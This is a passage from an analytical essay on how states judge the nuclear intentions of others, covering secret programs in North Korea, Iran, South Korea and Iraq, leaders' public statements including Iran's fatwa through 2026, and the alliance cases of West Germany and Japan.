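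In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that, according to NK News, made it impossible to test how much plutonium it had already produced. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon, then accepted a deal that froze the known plutonium plants but didn't settle how much plutonium North Korea had already made. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of also enriching uranium in secret, and the deal collapsed. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* reports that his inspectors had been unable to verify anything in North Korea since December 2002. The country left the NPT in January 2003.

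The charge had substance, since North Korea showed visiting Americans an enrichment plant in 2010, although how far the work had advanced by 2002 is still disputed. But because of the confrontation over enrichment, outsiders could no longer monitor the plants that the deal had frozen, and the first bomb North Korea tested, in 2006, probably used plutonium from those plants.

### Natanz, Arak and Fordow

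On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed two secret Iranian sites at a press conference in Washington. Its account is *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002). The site at Natanz was an enrichment plant, and the one at Arak was for producing heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and is useful for making plutonium.

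The exiles often credited with the discovery were probably not the first to know. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, cites press reports that American analysts had suspected the two sites for about a year and had given the IAEA the coordinates by mid-2002. The exiles also got the purpose of Natanz wrong, describing it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israel. On either account, the public learned of Natanz because someone with access to the intelligence chose to disclose it.

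The Monitor also points out that Iran's failure to disclose the plants, rather than the plants themselves, prompted the investigation. Governments then moved slowly. In November 2003 the IAEA's board censured Iran, and ElBaradei warned that further failures would not be tolerated, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Censures Iran for Secret Nuclear Efforts* (2003). The board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, three and a half years after the press conference and a month after Iran had resumed enrichment work at Natanz. Kerr (2013), in *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, counts six Council resolutions after the referral. Their requirements ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, and France, Germany and Britain began the process of restoring them in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

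The second discovery came while Iran was already under investigation. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about its Fordow plant, near Qom. Four days later a senior American official told reporters that Iran had disclosed the plant only because it knew American intelligence had found it. Common Dreams (2009) disputes this, arguing that the intelligence agencies did not know why Iran had come forward. The article suggests that Iran feared an American attack less than it had in early 2007.

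If the official was right, Iran would have kept Fordow secret for as long as it could, and a rival had to wonder what else Iran was hiding. If Iran hid the plant mainly to protect it from bombing, the secrecy is weaker evidence of a weapons plan. Either way, seven years of scrutiny had not produced a complete list of Iran's plants.

### Why South Korea escaped referral

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal to make 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of about 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. The metal came from an undeclared stock of about 154 kilograms that South Korea had made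 in the 1980s.

In 1982 researchers in Seoul had also tried to separate plutonium, dissolving fuel that contained about 0.7 grams of it. During this work, South Korea reported that the fuel was still in the reactor. A year later it wrote the same fuel off as unirradiated waste.

On 26 November the board called the failure to report these activities a "serious concern", but it noted that the quantities were small and welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. The table lists the features that might explain why the three countries fared so differently.

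| | North Korea, 1992–93 | Iran, 2002–06 | South Korea, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was hidden | Plutonium, grams or kilograms | Enrichment and heavy-water plants, earlier experiments | Milligrams of enriched uranium, under a gram of plutonium |
| How it came out | Inspectors' samples | Foreign intelligence and exiles | Admission, after inspectors had asked |
| Conduct afterwards | Refused access | Partial cooperation, then resumed enrichment | Opened its laboratories |
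| American ally | No | No | Yes |
| Time to referral | 11 months | 3½ years | Never |

Scale is an obvious reason for the leniency. The South Korean uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, over a million times less than the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity, whereas Iran was building a large plant at Natanz. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that South Korea had enriched uranium to a level useful only for weapons and that Iran at the time had not. But the enrichment level matters less when the product weighs only as much as a few grains of rice. Wolfsthal (2004) makes a better objection in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, arguing that the experiments had given South Korean scientists the experience they would need to make weapons material. The small quantities show that South Korea was not close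 to having a bomb, but it could still have been interested in building one.

The claim that South Korea reported itself is only partly true. In 1997 inspectors found plutonium particles in samples from the Seoul site, but South Korea admitted nothing when they asked about the particles two years later. It acknowledged the plutonium experiment in March 2004, after further samples confirmed the result. It also twice refused inspectors access to the laser laboratory, in December 2002 and April 2003, and denied that the laser work involved nuclear material. It disclosed the laser work after accepting the Additional Protocol, a wider inspection agreement that made discovery more likely. Iran also disclosed Fordow on its own, but got little credit because others already knew about it.

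Cooperation after the disclosure explains more. South Korea let inspectors interview its scientists, take samples and seal the dismantled equipment, while North Korea kept them out of the two sites that mattered. In November 2003 the board censured Iran without referring it to the Security Council, much as it treated South Korea a year later. The cases diverged after that, when Iran resumed enrichment and South Korea gave no sign of continuing. Libya also fits this explanation. It was not an American ally, and ElBaradei confirmed that it had run a secret enrichment program for many years. But it had renounced the program and let inspectors in, and the board reported it to the Council for information only.

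South Korea's account still had gaps. It maintained that the scientists had acted out of curiosity and without the government's knowledge. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that higher officials had probably known, since the work involved 14 government scientists, expensive equipment and past attempts to deceive the IAEA. South Korea had also run a weapons program in the 1970s, until the United States pressed it to stop. A less friendly audience could have portrayed these facts as alarming.

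The remaining explanation is South Korea's alliance with the United States. South Korea lobbied hard against referral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Agency Rebukes South Korea* (2004), and having powerful friends presumably helped. But Wolfsthal reports that some American hardliners, among them the senior State Department official John Bolton, wanted to send South Korea to the Security Council because that would make it easier to send Iran there too. The alliance probably helped South Korea less by protecting it at the board than by giving others a reason to believe it. Washington had stopped one South Korean bomb program and could expect to stop another. An American ally also risks less by opening its laboratories, since it need not worry that the inspectors' findings will help somebody bomb them.

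North Korea, South Korea's main enemy, responded differently from the board. RFE/RL (2004) reported that North Korea warned of an accelerated nuclear arms race. It also added the experiments to the matters it wanted resolved before returning to talks about its own program. This was convenient for North Korea and may have been mostly a bargaining tactic. Still, it had the best reason of any government to fear a South Korean bomb, and it gave no public sign that the small quantities and open laboratories reassured it.

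### Iraq's missing program

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons programs and "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" if nobody stopped it (Fuhrmann 2015, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*). The United States and its partners invaded the following March, and their search teams found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program after 1991.

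The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden a large weapons effort from inspectors before 1991. Fuhrmann notes that some of its plants survived the Gulf War partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. So by 2002, analysts could take a lack of evidence as a sign of further concealment.

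Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a secret program exists, and inspectors search and find nothing. If the government believes inspectors would find a real program four times out of five, its estimate should fall to 17 percent. If it believes they would find one only one time in five, because they missed the last one, its estimate should fall only to 44 percent. A state that has deceived inspectors therefore loses much of the benefit of telling the truth later. This is similar to the danger in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a rival that could easily miss an arms program may attack on weak evidence.

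The same study by Fuhrmann gives an example of the opposite mistake. In a July 1972 telegram, American diplomats concluded that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons and that there was no evidence it had decided to test one. Preparations for a test were already under way, and India set off a nuclear explosion two years later. Assuming the worst would have been correct for India but not for Iraq, so a record of secrecy can justify closer inspection much more easily than it can justify an attack.

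### Whether to reveal a secret site

A government that discovers another state's hidden plant may keep the discovery secret. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model the choice facing an enforcer, such as the United States, that has caught a state breaking the nonproliferation rules. In their model, the enforcer goes public if exposure and pressure would make the state stop, or if no other state would respond by arming. It stays silent if the state would not stop and others, on learning of the violation, would start their own weapons programs. Some would do so because the new bomb threatens them, and others because they would conclude that breaking the rules is common and carries little penalty.

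Carnegie and Carson test the model on 13 secret programs that were active after 1967, using declassified American documents. They find that Washington hid what it knew about five programs (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990) and disclosed what it knew about the other eight. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's program that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Alliances do not fully explain the pattern, because neither Iraq nor India was an American ally.

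All 13 cases fit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had to interpret documents to judge whether officials expected a state to give way and whether they expected others to follow it. The researchers also count quiet disclosure as publicity. When South Korea sought a bomb in the 1970s, for example, American officials warned potential suppliers in private and leaked the story to newspapers to avoid openly criticizing an ally. But the documents do show that officials worried about the effects of publicity, so some of the silence was clearly deliberate.

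If other governments know that Washington sometimes hides violations, they cannot be reassured when it makes no accusation, and they may arm against programs that do not exist. American silence about Iraq in the 1980s became known after the Gulf War, and Carnegie and Carson suggest that such episodes helped persuade states to give the IAEA stronger powers.

Even a government that wants to expose a secret plant may hold back to protect its satellites or spies. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international agency can ease this problem by receiving intelligence and keeping it confidential. They find that states shared more intelligence after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of undeclared plants fell. In the North Korean case, for example, the IAEA's board viewed the satellite pictures in a closed meeting. Acton (2014), in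 *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both the intelligence services and the inspectors but necessary for verification.

A rival considering force has a further reason to keep quiet, because a state that knows its plant has been found can move equipment, add air defences or invite inspectors. Israel made no public accusation before it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The most serious concerns about a secret plant may therefore not become public until the attack.

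## What leaders say and how rivals hear it

Rivals can hear what leaders say publicly about their nuclear programs without spies or satellites. Most of these statements promise peaceful use. Governments that want only electricity make the promise because it is true, but governments that want a bomb also make it, to put off sanctions or attack. Suppose a rival puts q, the chance that the program will end in a bomb, at 0.2, and believes that 99 percent of peaceful governments and 95 percent of those seeking a bomb make the promise. Hearing it lowers q only to 0.19. With the same numbers, q rises to 0.56 if the government stops making the promise, so the rival learns much more when a routine assurance ends than when it is repeated.

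An open wish for the bomb should carry more weight because it invites sanctions and perhaps an attack, which a government with only civilian aims has little reason to risk. If a tenth of the governments seeking a bomb say so openly, and only one in a hundred of the others ever claims to want one, such a statement raises q from 0.2 to 0.71. But some leaders talk about the bomb to look strong at home or to get something from an ally. If one in twenty of the governments not seeking a bomb does this, q rises only to 0.33, about the level at which a strike became tempting in the earlier example.

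In 1974 the Shah of Iran said that his country would certainly have nuclear weapons, and sooner than people expected. Fuhrmann recounts that the remark caused serious concern abroad, but it did not turn the Shah's friends into enemies. Three years later Israel was still proposing joint strikes on Iraq to him. President Nasser of Egypt, by contrast, was an enemy of Israel when he threatened in 1961 to match an Israeli bomb. But his threat was conditional, and Fuhrmann suspects that he was speaking partly to Egyptians and to other Arab leaders. Egypt also had very little to build with. Fuhrmann's list of latent states dates Egypt's first enrichment or reprocessing work to 1982, so Israel could believe the threat and still not expect an Egyptian bomb soon.

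### Do rivals act on what they hear?

Fuhrmann tested this in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, a 2015 conference draft that he marked as not for quotation, so its figures are provisional. He examined three costly signals: a public statement of intent to build the bomb, ratification of the NPT, and heavy investment in nuclear power. Ratification is costly because a state has to admit inspectors and risks its reputation if it cheats. Investment in power stations is informative because making fuel at home is rarely economical without many reactors to burn it, and a government that wants only a bomb doesn't need them.

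The data pair each latent state with its neighbours and the major powers for every year from 1945 to 2000, for 9,857 observations in total. A statement counts only if a leader or cabinet-level official clearly says the country will get nuclear weapons, and it counts for five years. Thirteen countries made such statements, and some, such as Iraq and Pakistan, did so more than once. The outcome is whether the other state started a militarized dispute.

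In simple comparisons, countries faced disputes about twice as often after a pro-bomb statement, about 40 percent less often if they had ratified the NPT, and nearly 30 percent less often if they had invested heavily in nuclear power. Once Fuhrmann controlled for military strength, distance, trade, regime type and past disputes, none of these three signals had a statistically significant association with disputes.

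The leader's background did matter. Holding other factors at typical values, a latent state was 67 percent more likely to face a dispute if its leader had once taken part in a rebellion. Fuhrmann attributes this to a mental shortcut. Officials think of a country that builds the bomb as a risk-taker that ignores rules, and a former rebel fits that picture. A 1961 CIA assessment, for example, described Fidel Castro as constantly needing to rebel and find an adversary. The suspicion may be justified, because other research finds that former rebels behave more aggressively in office.

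Pro-bomb statements may matter as much as a leader's past as a rebel. Fuhrmann's estimate for statements is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from odds of a dispute about a fifth lower to odds more than twice as high. The estimate for former rebels is larger, but the two are too close together for these data to show a real difference.

Among pairs of states that were already rivals, even the effect of a rebel past disappeared. That sample has only 855 observations, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the result makes sense if rivals have already made up their minds about each other. An Israeli official in the 1980s, for example, would have distrusted an Iraqi leader whatever he had done in his youth.

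Fuhrmann also studied attacks on nuclear sites and serious plans for them, and pro-bomb statements made no significant difference there either. A leader's past as a rebel mattered only after he added cases that his coding rules had left out. For example, the rules had excluded Israel's plans against Pakistan because Pakistan was too far away to count as a potential target. The data contain 40 cases, and the first version left out 21 of them, so a few coding decisions can change the result.

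### Belief without a dispute

Fuhrmann could not observe what officials believed, so he inferred it from what their governments did. But a statement can change a belief without leading to a dispute. By Fuhrmann's own account, many officials in Moscow and Washington were anxious about the West German nuclear question until Bonn ratified the NPT in 1975, and then considered it settled. The Shah's remark also worried governments that had no wish to threaten him.

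A rival that now expects a bomb may also hold back because it thinks a strike would do it more harm than good, or become more cautious for fear of provoking a state that has just said it is willing to build one. Opposite reactions could then cancel out in the average, as with latency itself.

Leaders also choose when to speak. Those who expect an air raid in response will probably keep quiet, while those with a strong protector or a distant enemy can boast more safely. The statements in the data may therefore come mostly from leaders who had good reason to think nobody would attack them. If so, the data would hide much of the danger of such talk for other leaders.

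### Threatening to build a bomb for something in return

In 1973, before Spain joined NATO, its government gave Henry Kissinger a study showing it could build a nuclear weapon quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a request for more protection. According to Volpe, Italy used the prospect of an unrestricted nuclear program to seek more military help. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium unless Washington gave it energy aid. American officials suspected in 1979 that Pakistan, too, might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return. South Korean and Saudi leaders have also used the possibility of building a bomb to bargain with Washington.

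Volpe expects a moderate amount of latency to work best, because the other side has to believe both the threat to build a bomb and the promise to stop. A deal is worth more to Washington the more it lowers the chance of a bomb. To use invented numbers, a deal with a country that has no fuel-making plants might lower that chance from 5% to 2%, which would hardly justify concessions. For a country that has just learned to make fissile material, the chance might fall from 60% to 10%. For one that is weeks from a weapon, it might fall only from 90% to 60%, because Washington would suspect that the work was continuing in secret.

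Volpe calls the middle range of latency the "sweet spot". In his studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, it consistently corresponds to the ability to produce fissile material. Poland has too little latency. Its prime minister said in March 2025 that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons, but the country has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and Fuhrmann expects its threats to convince neither Washington nor Moscow.

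Three cases are a small base for a general rule, and Volpe (2023) acknowledges in *Leveraging Latency* that the threat failed for many states in the longer record. The theory also mainly concerns what Washington will concede, and a neighbour that expects to be the bomb's target may prefer to attack. Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree over whether a state close to a bomb can still reassure its rivals, partly because Fuhrmann is explaining how states deter attacks and Volpe how they win concessions. A state can deter an attack if its rival fears what would follow. To win concessions, it needs the rival to trust its promise, which is harder when it could break its word within a week.

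By 2022, Iran had a breakout time of perhaps a week. Its threat to build a bomb was easy to believe, but it was probably too close to having one for rivals to trust a promise to stop.

### Iran's ruling against the bomb

Iranian officials had long described their program as useful even without a weapon. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbours would "draw the proper conclusion". In 2012 Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former nuclear negotiator, called enrichment a "virtual deterrent". Some Israelis drew the conclusion Rafsanjani wanted, and it alarmed them. The diplomat Alon Pinkas wrote in 2021 that Iran was already a nuclear state because of its technology.

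Against this, Iran offered a fatwa, or religious ruling, in which Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam. Shapoo (2026), in *With Ali Khamenei gone, who will restrain Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons?*, dates it to an oral statement in October 2003. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's 'nuclear fatwa' die with him?* (2026) reports that no clear text was ever publicly available. Shapoo notes that Khamenei sometimes forbade developing, stockpiling and using the weapons, and at other times seemed to forbid only their use.

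Shapoo argues that the ruling is hard to reverse because it is a public ban from the country's highest religious authority. If so, it is more credible than a foreign ministry's assurance. But the consequences of reversing it would fall on Iran's leaders at home, and foreigners can't easily judge how serious those would be. The ban can also be suspended. Naqvi explains in *The atomic fatwa* that a doctrine of expediency lets the supreme leader set aside even basic religious rules when the state's survival is at risk. A rival planning for the worst would therefore expect Iran to drop the ban when it most wanted a bomb.

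In 2021 Khamenei combined the ban with a boast, saying that nobody could stop Iran if it decided to build a nuclear weapon, and that its Islamic thinking was the reason it had not decided to. A listener could take this as reassurance or as a reminder of what Iran could do.

In the spring of 2024, during a confrontation with Israel, the hints became more direct. In April a senior commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, said that Israeli threats could prompt Iran to change its nuclear doctrine. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would have "no choice" but to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened (Dawn). Iran International's *Iran to Change Nuclear Doctrine if Sites Attacked, Says Official* gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which an attack on the nuclear sites alone could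 be enough to prompt the change. Days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that the doctrine had not changed (Sputnik, *Tehran Says No Changes Made to Iran's Nuclear Doctrine*, 2024).

These statements were threats to build a bomb if Iran was attacked, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. They probably wouldn't count as pro-bomb statements in his 2015 data, since Kharrazi was an adviser and denied that Iran had decided anything. Fuhrmann warned in April 2025 that some American and Israeli officials already believed Iran was determined to build a bomb, and that this belief made such threats useless against them and strengthened calls for an attack.

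### Intent and capability in Washington

American intelligence agencies did not share that belief. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that they had assessed that Iran was not building a weapon. In June President Trump said, "She's wrong", according to Roll Call (2026). That month Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

Gabbard's assessment was that Khamenei had not decided to build a nuclear weapon. It could not predict what he would decide the following year, or what his successor would decide. At the time, Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium was growing quickly. A president could accept everything Gabbard said and still set q high because he expected a later decision and doubted that he would hear of it in time. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Trump, however, said the assessment itself was wrong.

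The two diverged again after the war of February 2026 began. Trump said he had attacked because of an "imminent threat". In written testimony that March, Gabbard stated that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reported that she did not read that passage aloud. According to the published *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she told the hearing that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and was refusing inspectors access to key sites. A country can do that without rebuilding its centrifuge halls, so the two versions don't flatly contradict each other, but they leave very different impressions. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told the same hearing that Iran had posed an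 "immediate threat" and cited its missile buildup, according to ABC News (2026).

Neither official publicly pointed to a new Iranian decision to build a bomb. The case for war rested more on what Iran could do and on distrust of its government than on anything an Iranian leader had said.

### After Khamenei

The February attack killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. In mid-March the foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that Iran's position would not change significantly, but added that fatwas depend on the jurist who issues them and that the new leader had not yet given his view (Reuters' *Iran’s nuclear doctrine not likely to change, Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi says*). Naqvi argues that a fatwa stops binding the wider community when its author dies, whereas a state decree would have stayed in force until repealed. According to The National, such rulings can outlive their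 author but need his successor to reaffirm them. On either view, rivals had reason to notice whether Mojtaba Khamenei repeated his father's promise. Iranian state media continued to praise the fatwa, as in Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (July 2026).

Later that month, reports emerged of a new American assessment that Mojtaba Khamenei wanted a nuclear warhead that could fit on a long-range missile (Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026)). If that is right, the attack helped produce an intention that American intelligence had not found a year earlier. Outsiders have little to check the assessment against, because no independently verified picture or recording of the new leader has appeared since February (Isfahani's *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*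 (2026)). Even Isfahani, a harsh critic of the government who thinks the old fatwa never prohibited the bomb, can confirm only that messages have gone out in Mojtaba Khamenei's name.

By November 2026, Friday prayer leaders in Iran were demanding the bomb from the pulpit. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of NPT membership and military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity" (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the national security council, said no new decision had been made. President Masoud Pezeshkian still supported a peaceful doctrine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*.

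Trump may have helped the advocates of an Iranian bomb by supporting their argument that it would deter an attack. In September he told a Republican convention that if Iran had a nuclear weapon, he would be phoning its supreme leader to ask what he could do for him instead of bombing him (Vanguardia's *Irán debate su doctrina nuclear tras dos guerras con EU e Israel*).

It is hard to tell how much of this talk reflects a plan. The analyst Omid Memarian suggested that it might also serve as leverage in talks that Qatar was mediating, according to Actualno's *Повече иранци искат ядрена бомба сега, отколкото преди войната на Тръмп*, a Bulgarian summary of New York Times reporting. That would be Volpe's strategy, but Washington now has even less reason to trust Iran's promises. Pro-bomb talk also becomes less informative as it becomes more common, because people with no say in the decision join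 in. Even so, Kourosh Ahmadi, a former Iranian diplomat, warned that such rhetoric made it harder for officials to prevent another war.

Despite the July assessment and the sermons, Washington hesitated to attack again. American intelligence estimated, with low confidence, that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and this was a factor in the decision, according to The Times of Israel's *US intelligence believes Iran could still have up to 2,500 missiles*. Trump reportedly told advisers that he might hold off if Iran and its Yemeni allies, the Houthis, avoided new provocations. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reportedly still wanted to strike. Both men could read the same Iranian speeches, so their disagreement more likely came from how much each feared an Iranian bomb and how much retaliation he would accept.

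## Alliances: West Germany and Japan

Iran had no ally willing to fight for it when Israel and the United States attacked. West Germany and Japan had American troops on their soil and an American promise of defence, and that promise may well explain why nobody attacked their nuclear plants. But it reassured some governments far more than others, and parts of the West German arrangement frightened the Soviet bloc more than the country's nuclear plants did.

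### How an ally changes a rival's view

A state under a nuclear umbrella, meaning a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend it, has less need for its own bomb, so a rival should set q lower in the strike condition. The protector can lower q further by restraining its ally, since it often supplies the fuel and can threaten to withdraw its troops. An attacker also risks war with the protector, which raises c, what the attacker stands to lose by striking. A higher c makes an attack less likely but doesn't reduce the rival's fear of the program.

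American protection doesn't always remove an ally's motive for building a bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. According to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 states under American protection that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, which all hosted large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons. Washington mostly protected states in danger, which had the most reason to want a bomb, so the count doesn't prove that protection is useless. Gerzhoy argues that protected states want a bomb as well as protection because they can never be sure the protection will last.

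An alliance can also raise fear in the opposing camp. The protector may share its nuclear weapons, giving the ally access to them without having to build its own. The ally may feel safe enough to press old claims against its neighbours. The protector may also be lenient about the ally's nuclear program because it values the alliance. Measures that reassure a nervous ally, such as a bigger part in planning nuclear war, are often the ones its rivals most dislike.

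### German access to American weapons

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, in exchange for sovereignty. The promise did not cover making them abroad with partners. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the top American military officer wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote that autumn that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. He made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister of atomic affairs, the defence minister. West Germany also joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

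West Germany did not try again, but it left the possibility open. When President Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he still stood by the 1954 promise, Adenauer said he did, but that it was binding only while "circumstances remain unchanged". American diplomats in Bonn, the West German capital, found no intention to build a bomb, but thought any responsible German leader would keep the possibility in mind.

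The Soviet bloc worried most about the American nuclear weapons already in West Germany. Miller notes that West German troops had physical access to some of them under a NATO plan. In 1957 Poland proposed a zone without nuclear weapons that would cover both German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. If he is right, this fear helped cause one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War when West Germany had no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

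In December 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force with crews from several member countries. American officials hoped that a share in it would keep West Germany from wanting a bomb of its own. West Germany became its only firm supporter because it saw the force as a way to tie American nuclear weapons to Europe's defence. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected that it would help West Germany push NATO toward more aggressive policies. The Soviet Union saw the force as a step toward a German bomb and came to reject any nonproliferation treaty that would allow such a force.

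West Germany's allies were anxious too. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, President Johnson warned the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, about leaving Germany's status unsettled. He said some 17-year-old there might be a "20-year-old little Hitler" in three years.

Johnson gave up the Multilateral Force, which Britain and France disliked and which stood in the way of a treaty with Moscow. West Germany instead got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where members without nuclear weapons could discuss nuclear plans but had no control over the weapons. The Soviet Union softened its objections, so the two superpowers could agree on the terms of the NPT.

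### What settled the German question

Gerzhoy credits American pressure. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, warned the West German envoy Rainer Barzel that if West Germany refused the treaty and built its own nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might be destroyed in the difficult period afterwards. Miller finds it convincing that threats and assurances together made West German leaders back away from the bomb. He adds that they may not have expected such pressure, because Washington had no firm reputation for punishing proliferation until the 1970s.

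There are good reasons to doubt that the threat was decisive. West German leaders had already decided against a national bomb, and Barzel left the warning out of his written summary for Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, because his party was divided over it. General American pressure probably mattered more than this one threat. Kiesinger said privately in 1969 that in the end one could do nothing against a superpower, and that West Germany would have to sign. His foreign minister, Willy Brandt, feared that nobody would defend the country if it refused.

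West Germany also won concessions. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic agency, would carry out the IAEA's controls, which eased German fears of Soviet inspectors spying on their industry. The treaty would run for 25 years instead of indefinitely. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty on 28 November. He wanted better relations with the East, and the Soviet bloc had asked West Germany to show its sincerity by signing the NPT, accepting the border between East Germany and Poland, and no longer shunning governments that recognized East Germany.

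Meanwhile West Germany's nuclear capability was growing. In March 1970 the country signed the Treaty of Almelo with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium jointly with centrifuges. The partners put their first plants in the Netherlands and Britain, and West Germany did not open its own centrifuge plant, at Gronau, until 1985. The arrangement gave German engineers the skill to enrich uranium but also let two other governments see much of what they were doing. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that West German power reactors would within several years produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors operating and twelve under construction.

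Soviet alarm fell while West German capability rose, so politics must explain the change. American troops cannot explain it alone, because they were there in 1958, when Soviet fear was intense, and still there in 1975, when it had eased. They still mattered, because the fear of losing them had driven Adenauer toward a bomb. Signing the treaty wasn't enough either, since Soviet leaders still doubted West German intentions in December 1969. By Fuhrmann's account, their worry lasted until West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

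Détente came in between. In 1970 Brandt concluded treaties with Moscow and Warsaw that accepted Europe's existing borders, which gave West Germany less to fight about and made its nuclear promise easier to believe. The NPT then bound later chancellors to inspections. It seems most likely that détente reduced the fear, the NPT made the improvement last, and the troops kept West Germany from reconsidering. But all of this happened within a few years, so we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

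### The dispute over Tokai

Japan had doubts about American protection too. After China's 1964 test, a study for its government recommended developing the capacity to build a bomb without building one. In 1969, as the United States began to withdraw from Vietnam, Japan made centrifuges a national priority. It signed the NPT in 1970, but conservatives in the ruling party opposed ratification, arguing that Japan would be giving up the bomb for decades while Washington could end the alliance on a year's notice. The government obtained new American assurances in April 1975 and ratified the treaty in June 1976.

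A year later the United States and Japan quarrelled over Japan's first sizeable reprocessing plant, at Tokai. Nearly all of Japan's used fuel had been enriched in the United States, and an earlier agreement gave Washington a say in whether Japan could reprocess it. President Carter had campaigned against the spread of plutonium and wanted the plant stopped. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called it a matter of life and death for a country with so little energy of its own. According to The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003), Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, persuaded Carter to give way by warning of harm to the alliance.

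American officials explained their reasoning to Carter that July. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, drew on a joint technical team that had compared 14 ways of running the plant. They offered Carter three choices:

- Japan could run the plant as designed, with a limited amount of American fuel, to test new safeguards equipment.
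- It could reprocess about 70 tons of fuel as designed and then experiment with coprocessing, which leaves uranium mixed with the plutonium.
- It could run the plant only for coprocessing, after costly changes.

They recommended the second option. In return, Japan would postpone a much larger plant, separate only the plutonium it needed for research on advanced reactors, and accept continuous IAEA inspection. The third option would have limited pure plutonium the most, but they expected Japan to resent it because Washington had not asked the same of Western Europe.

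The officials hardly mentioned the danger of a Japanese bomb. They worried mostly about precedent, since Brazil, Pakistan or India might demand the same treatment. They did warn that even technically perfect safeguards could not solve the problem, because a state could end them. In September the two governments agreed on a two-year trial.

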